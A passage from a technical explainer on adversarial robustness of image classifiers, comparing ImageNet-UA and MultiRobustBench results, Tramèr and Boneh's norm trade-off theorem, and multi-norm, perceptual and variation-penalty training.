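Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with each network trained against one kind of perturbation. They then attacked every network with five kinds: l-infinity, l2, l1, elastic warping of the image, and changes to its JPEG coefficients. They used six or seven sizes of each kind, for 32 attacks in total.

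The range of sizes matters because almost any defence looks good against a very weak attack and bad against a very strong one. Kang and colleagues set the smallest size so that a network trained on it lost hardly any accuracy. At the largest size, the attack either substantially lowered accuracy or changed the images enough to confuse people.

Training against one kind of perturbation sometimes reduced robustness to others. Training against strong warping generally raised accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under everything else. Compared with training on l-infinity examples, training on l2 examples gave slightly lower accuracy under l-infinity attacks but higher accuracy under the other four kinds, so it was the better choice for robustness to unfamiliar perturbations.

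Kang and colleagues then built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen attacks". The first edition had six test attacks: l1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers parts of the image with striped patterns. For each attack, they divided a network's accuracy over six attack sizes by the best accuracy reached by networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means the network matched that best accuracy. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with the l2 limit converted to pixel values between 0 and 1.

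| Training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l-infinity, 8/255, and l2, 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

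Training on l-infinity examples at 4/255 tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, which is good evidence that some robustness transfers. But a developer who chose the training limit by l-infinity score would pick 16/255, where the score on unforeseen attacks is about five points below its peak. When the training limit is too high, the network seems to specialise in resisting l-infinity changes.

The l-infinity column covers attacks from 1/255 to 32/255, and training at 1/255 alone raised the score from 7.3 to 46.4. Some protection probably extends to attacks above the training limit, although the score also includes attacks at 1/255 itself.

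### The 2023 edition of ImageNet-UA

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, because Kang and colleagues replaced most of the attacks and the scoring in a 2023 edition led by Maximilian Kaufmann. The new edition has eight core attacks and reports plain accuracy averaged over them. Like the JPEG attack, the others run PGD on the settings of a visual effect instead of on the pixels. Developers may not train on the test attacks, and a study with human participants checked that the altered images kept their meaning.

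These are the accuracies of three ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet task.

| Attack | No adversarial training | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| JPEG coefficients | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
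| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Training on l-infinity examples helped a fair amount against snow and wood grain, even though neither looks much like pixel noise. It did almost nothing against Gabor noise or overlaid polygons, the attacks in this set closest to a pasted patch. The benefit against pixelation, the attack closest to a blur, was in between.

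Kang and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline, but in this table its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without JPEG, the averages are 10.4% for l-infinity training and 10.2% for l2 training. One likely reason is that JPEG's transform is close to a rotation of the pixel values. A rotation preserves l2 distances but generally not l-infinity distances, so an l2 ball in pixel space remains close to an l2 ball in JPEG coefficients.

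Larger networks trained on l-infinity examples did much better. A vision transformer trained at 4/255 averaged 25.8%, close to the benchmark's best score of 27.7%. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 22.3% after training at 4/255, while an ordinarily trained one of similar size scored 9.7%. If someone reported such gains for joint training without a PGD-only baseline, most of the improvement would be due to l-infinity training in general.

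DINOv2, the network with the best score, was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, without adversarial training. Its accuracy under l-infinity PGD at 4/255 was only 15.3%, compared with 57.1% for the adversarially trained transformer. DINOv2 was more accurate under the polygon attack (46.2% versus 8.1%), but the transformer was more accurate under the JPEG attack (52.6% versus 14.3%). Their similar averages are therefore not evidence that they rely on the same stable features.

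ImageNet-UA also helps separate robustness to ordinary corruption from robustness to attack. Performance on a standard test of random blur, noise and weather correlated with performance on unoptimised versions of the eight effects. After PGD optimised the effects, the results looked more like those for robustness to pixel-norm attacks.

### Good averages and very bad worst cases

An average over attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured both the average and the worst case for 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. It used nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each: three limited by pixel norms, one that recolours the image, two that warp it, two JPEG attacks, and one limited by a measure of visual similarity.

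Their score, the competitiveness ratio, compares a network with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the attack in question:

$$\text{CR}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the tested network}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist}}$$

If the specialist keeps 50% accuracy and the tested network 20%, the ratio is 40%. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy prevents a very strong attack, which defeats the specialist too, from dominating the results.

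The highest average ratio was 67.76, but the highest ratio any network achieved on its worst attack was 3.30. Because a specialist can't be more than 100% accurate, that network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

Warping was the hardest kind of change for most networks. Surprisingly, a network trained on l-infinity examples had the best ratio on elastic warping, 38.48, although it ranked only seventh on average over all the attacks. Dai and colleagues also tested perceptual training, which limits changes by visual similarity. As this training went on, the average ratio rose, but elastic warping brought the worst-case ratio down. Adding a million synthetic images improved the average and left the worst case about the same.

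Small ResNets generally did better than large ones in those experiments, the reverse of what researchers usually find for a single norm. Improvements on an l-infinity leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar perturbations. Both benchmarks date from 2023, so newer defences may have narrowed the gaps.

### Why robustness in one norm can cost robustness in another

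Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a single classifier can withstand two kinds of change at all. They studied artificial data in which each input has one strong coordinate and d weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1)$$

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each weak coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is α/√d for some positive constant α. With many coordinates, η is tiny, so one weak coordinate gives almost no information about the label, but thousands of them together can give a lot.

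For example, with 10,000 weak coordinates, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.03. The sum of the weak coordinates has mean 300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker limited to an l-infinity perturbation of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06. This moves the mean of their sum from 300 to −300, but the attacker can't change the sign of the strong coordinate. An attacker limited to an l1 perturbation of 2 can move the strong coordinate from 1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak coordinates by at most 2.

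| Classifier | Clean | l-infinity, 0.06 | l1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |

Each classifier is robust to one attack and useless against the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

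The proof rests on an ambiguous input. Suppose the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. This could be an input of class +1 after the l-infinity attack, or an input of class −1 after the l1 attack, and the two cases have exactly the same distribution. Whatever the classifier answers, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. Let p be the probability that it answers +1 on such inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, where the strong coordinate points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracies under these two attacks are

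$$\text{l-infinity: } \tfrac12(1+p-q)\qquad\qquad \text{l1: } \tfrac12(1+q-p)$$

They add up to exactly 1, so the average accuracy is one half. Stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower it.

FGSM and PGD both belong to the first attacker, so training on either or both would teach a classifier to rely on the strong coordinate, the one the l1 attacker can reverse.

A second theorem covers rotations and small shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the coordinates in a grid, make the strong coordinate normally distributed around the label, and let the attacker move it to any of N positions. A classifier that ignores those positions is robust to this movement but must rely on the weak coordinates, so l-infinity noise defeats it. A classifier that relies on the strong coordinate fails when the attacker moves it in among the others. The average error is at least one half minus a term that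 shrinks like 1/√N.

### What the theorem leaves open about photographs

The theorem depends on the two attackers together being able to reverse all the information in the input. It no longer holds if the input has one more coordinate, equal to 3y. The l1 attacker can reduce that coordinate's magnitude from 3 to 1 and the l-infinity attacker can reduce it to 2.94, but neither can change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is perfectly accurate under both attacks.

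Photographs probably contain information that survives both l1 and l-infinity attacks, since people can still recognise most objects after either attack at the usual perturbation limits. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They suggest that current networks rely on superficial statistics with similar properties, in which case the trade-off would result from how networks learn rather than from the images themselves.

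The theorem therefore explains well how l-infinity training can increase vulnerability to other kinds of perturbation, but it can't predict the size of the effect on CIFAR-10. The measurements are better evidence of that.

### The measured cost of covering several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity changes of 4/255, l1 changes of 7.8, or both, using the average and "larger" rules described earlier. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both kinds of attack.

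| Training | l-infinity | l1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of the two losses | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Larger of the two losses | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The best combined network was 5.3 points less accurate than the l-infinity specialist under l-infinity attacks, and 3.7 points less accurate than the l1 specialist under l1 attacks. Without these losses, its score in the last column could have reached 66.2%. The losses are modest compared with the rise in accuracy under both attacks, from 16.4% to 61.1%.

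Robustness also transferred better from l1 to l-infinity attacks than the reverse. Training on l1 examples alone gave 53.4% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, while training on l-infinity examples gave only 16.4% under l1 attacks. An undefended network scored 0% under both, so l-infinity training still gave some robustness to l1 attacks.

Rotations and shifts were harder to withstand without training on them directly. The model trained only on l-infinity perturbations had about 9% accuracy when the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy under the worse of the two to 65.7%.

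The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that networks readily learn a separate rule for each attack. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves an obvious trace, black pixels at the edges. A network could have used one specialist's rule when it found black edges and the other's when it didn't, and averaged about 77% accuracy, but the network trained on the average of the losses reached 73.0%. Tramèr and Boneh found this puzzling and suggested that adversarial training may have trouble finding such solutions. FGSM and PGD leave much fainter traces, so a network trained on them might be even less likely to learn two rules, but this would not make its single rule robust to rotation.

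A model that is robust to each kind of change separately can still lose accuracy when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses part of the l-infinity limit and part of the rotation limit on the same image. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l-infinity with l1 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about three points, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This is consistent with their result that, for a linear classifier, a mixture of two pixel norms is no stronger than the stronger of the two.

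### Apparent transfer on MNIST

PGD can exaggerate how much robustness transfers to other kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD, but only 14.0% under an l2 attack that uses no gradients. Its accuracy was 11.3% when they counted the worst result over all their l2 attacks, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network. Under l1 attacks, it did no better than the undefended network, with 12.1% accuracy compared with 12.4%.

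The cause was the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore any pixel value below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an l-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.3 can't push them past that threshold, but an l2 attacker can, by concentrating much of its allowed change on one pixel. However, the gradient through the threshold is zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD can't use the gradient to find which pixels to change.

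Networks trained on all three norms still learned the same threshold and masked their gradients against l1 and l2 attacks, even though they had trained on those attacks. The better of the two networks had 52.4% accuracy under the worst of the three kinds of attack. Matching each specialist network against the attack it was trained on would have given 71.8%, the l2 specialist's accuracy under l2 attacks.

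Photographs have few pixels at exactly zero, so this trick is less useful on them. But the ImageNet-UA attacks all rely on gradients, and accuracy measured against them is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the same reason as any other PGD score. A claim that joint training protects against a new norm needs at least one test with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Training on several norms

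*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reduces the downside of covering several norms by using the combined PGD attack mentioned earlier. Unlike separate PGD attacks, the combined attack can switch norms between steps.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1, a network trained this way withstood attacks in all three norms on 47.0% of images, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. On MNIST, the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%, respectively. Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4% for a simple combination at the same MNIST limits, so part of the gap may come from how each group trained and attacked its networks.

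In 2022, Croce and Hein proposed a quicker method, fine-tuning a network that is already robust. This could suit a developer who has a network that resists l-infinity attacks and later needs protection against attacks in other norms.

These results concern norms that the networks trained on. There is moderately encouraging evidence that training on several norms also helps against other perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark in Kang and colleagues' 2023 edition, a network trained with Madaan and colleagues' method, which learns its own training noise for several norms, had 51.1% accuracy. The edition's table gives 45.8% for l2 training and 41.5% for l-infinity training, but its text puts the best single-norm baseline at 21.4%. If the table is right, the gain is about five points rather than thirty.

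Extra training data can improve robustness as much as joint training does. When Kang and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images with smaller perturbation limits, l-infinity training reached 51.5% and l2 training reached 51.2%. In MultiRobustBench, a network trained only on l2 examples, with a million synthetic images, had an average ratio of 65.44. The top-ranked method, which trained on three norms, scored 67.76 with extra data and 63.54 without it.

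### Perceptual distance and steady features

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced, replaces pixel norms with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. It computes the estimate from the internal features of an image classifier. If φ(x) is the list of those features, suitably scaled, the perturbation set is

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

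This set can contain small warps, colour shifts and noise together, so the network trains on many kinds of change without the developer listing them. On a 100-class version of the 2023 ImageNet-UA test, the method had 26.2% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the best pixel-norm training.

Such a broad set may already contain some of the test attacks, which would make the result weaker evidence of generalisation but no less useful to someone who wants protection. The method also depends on how strongly the classifier behind φ reacts to visible changes. If it barely reacts to one, the set may include images that look quite different to a person. A classifier that reacts too strongly leads the set to exclude changes that people would hardly notice.

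The variation penalty of Dai and colleagues, from 2022, comes closer to the idea of invariant features. It penalises how much the network's high-level features h vary over the training set of perturbations:

$$V(x)=\max_{x_1,\,x_2\in S(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|$$

Comparing FGSM features with PGD features would measure the distance between just one pair of points in S(x), so the result can be far smaller than V.

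Adding the variation penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy on the 100-class test from 26.2% to 29.5%. The same combination ranked first in MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, with a ratio of 3.30 against 3.04 for perceptual training alone. Training explicitly for steady features can therefore help against unfamiliar changes, as REx's better accuracy under warping also suggested, but neither result comes from plain joint training. The penalty depends on the set over which it measures variation. Under an l-infinity limit, it would be the same for models A and B in the earlier linear example, because both models' scores can vary by 0.8.

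### What FGSM adds by comparison

These methods differ most in what they add to training from outside the l-infinity set. The table includes PixMix, an augmentation that randomly mixes training images with other, visually complex pictures. Accuracies are from the 2023 edition of ImageNet-UA or its CIFAR-10 version, and are comparable only within a row.

| Added to training | Information about other kinds of change | Accuracy before and after |
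|---|---|---|
| More norms (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial examples in those norms | 45.8% to 51.1% |
| Perceptual distance (100 ImageNet classes) | An estimate of which changes look small to people | 22.6% to 26.2% |
| Variation penalty on top of that | No new changes, but a direct preference for steady features | 26.2% to 29.5% |
| PixMix with l-infinity training at 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | Random changes of pattern, with no attacker | 41.4% to 47.4% |
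| FGSM with PGD at the same limit | None | No published figure found |

The PixMix results count somewhat against the idea that general features come from adding a second attack. PixMix uses no attack, yet it added six points to l-infinity training and raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. By itself it reached only 15.0%, so the adversarial examples were still necessary. Random variety and a worst-case search seem to complement each other better than two similar searches are likely to.

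The joint l-infinity and l2 networks in the first edition of ImageNet-UA are a more direct comparison, because their training combined two attacks. Adding l2 examples to l-infinity training at 8/255 raised the score on unforeseen attacks from 42.2 to 50.8. But l2 training alone reached 50.7 with half the compute, so the l-infinity examples contributed almost nothing. Combining l-infinity with l1 gave worse scores than l1 training alone.

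Adding a second attack can therefore help a great deal when it supplies a kind of change the first lacks, though training on the second attack alone may work just as well. Adding FGSM with the same norm and limit as PGD could still affect robustness to perturbations outside their shared set by changing which l-infinity solution the network finds. Comparing PGD-only and joint networks on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, with the same compute for each, would test this with fairly modest resources.
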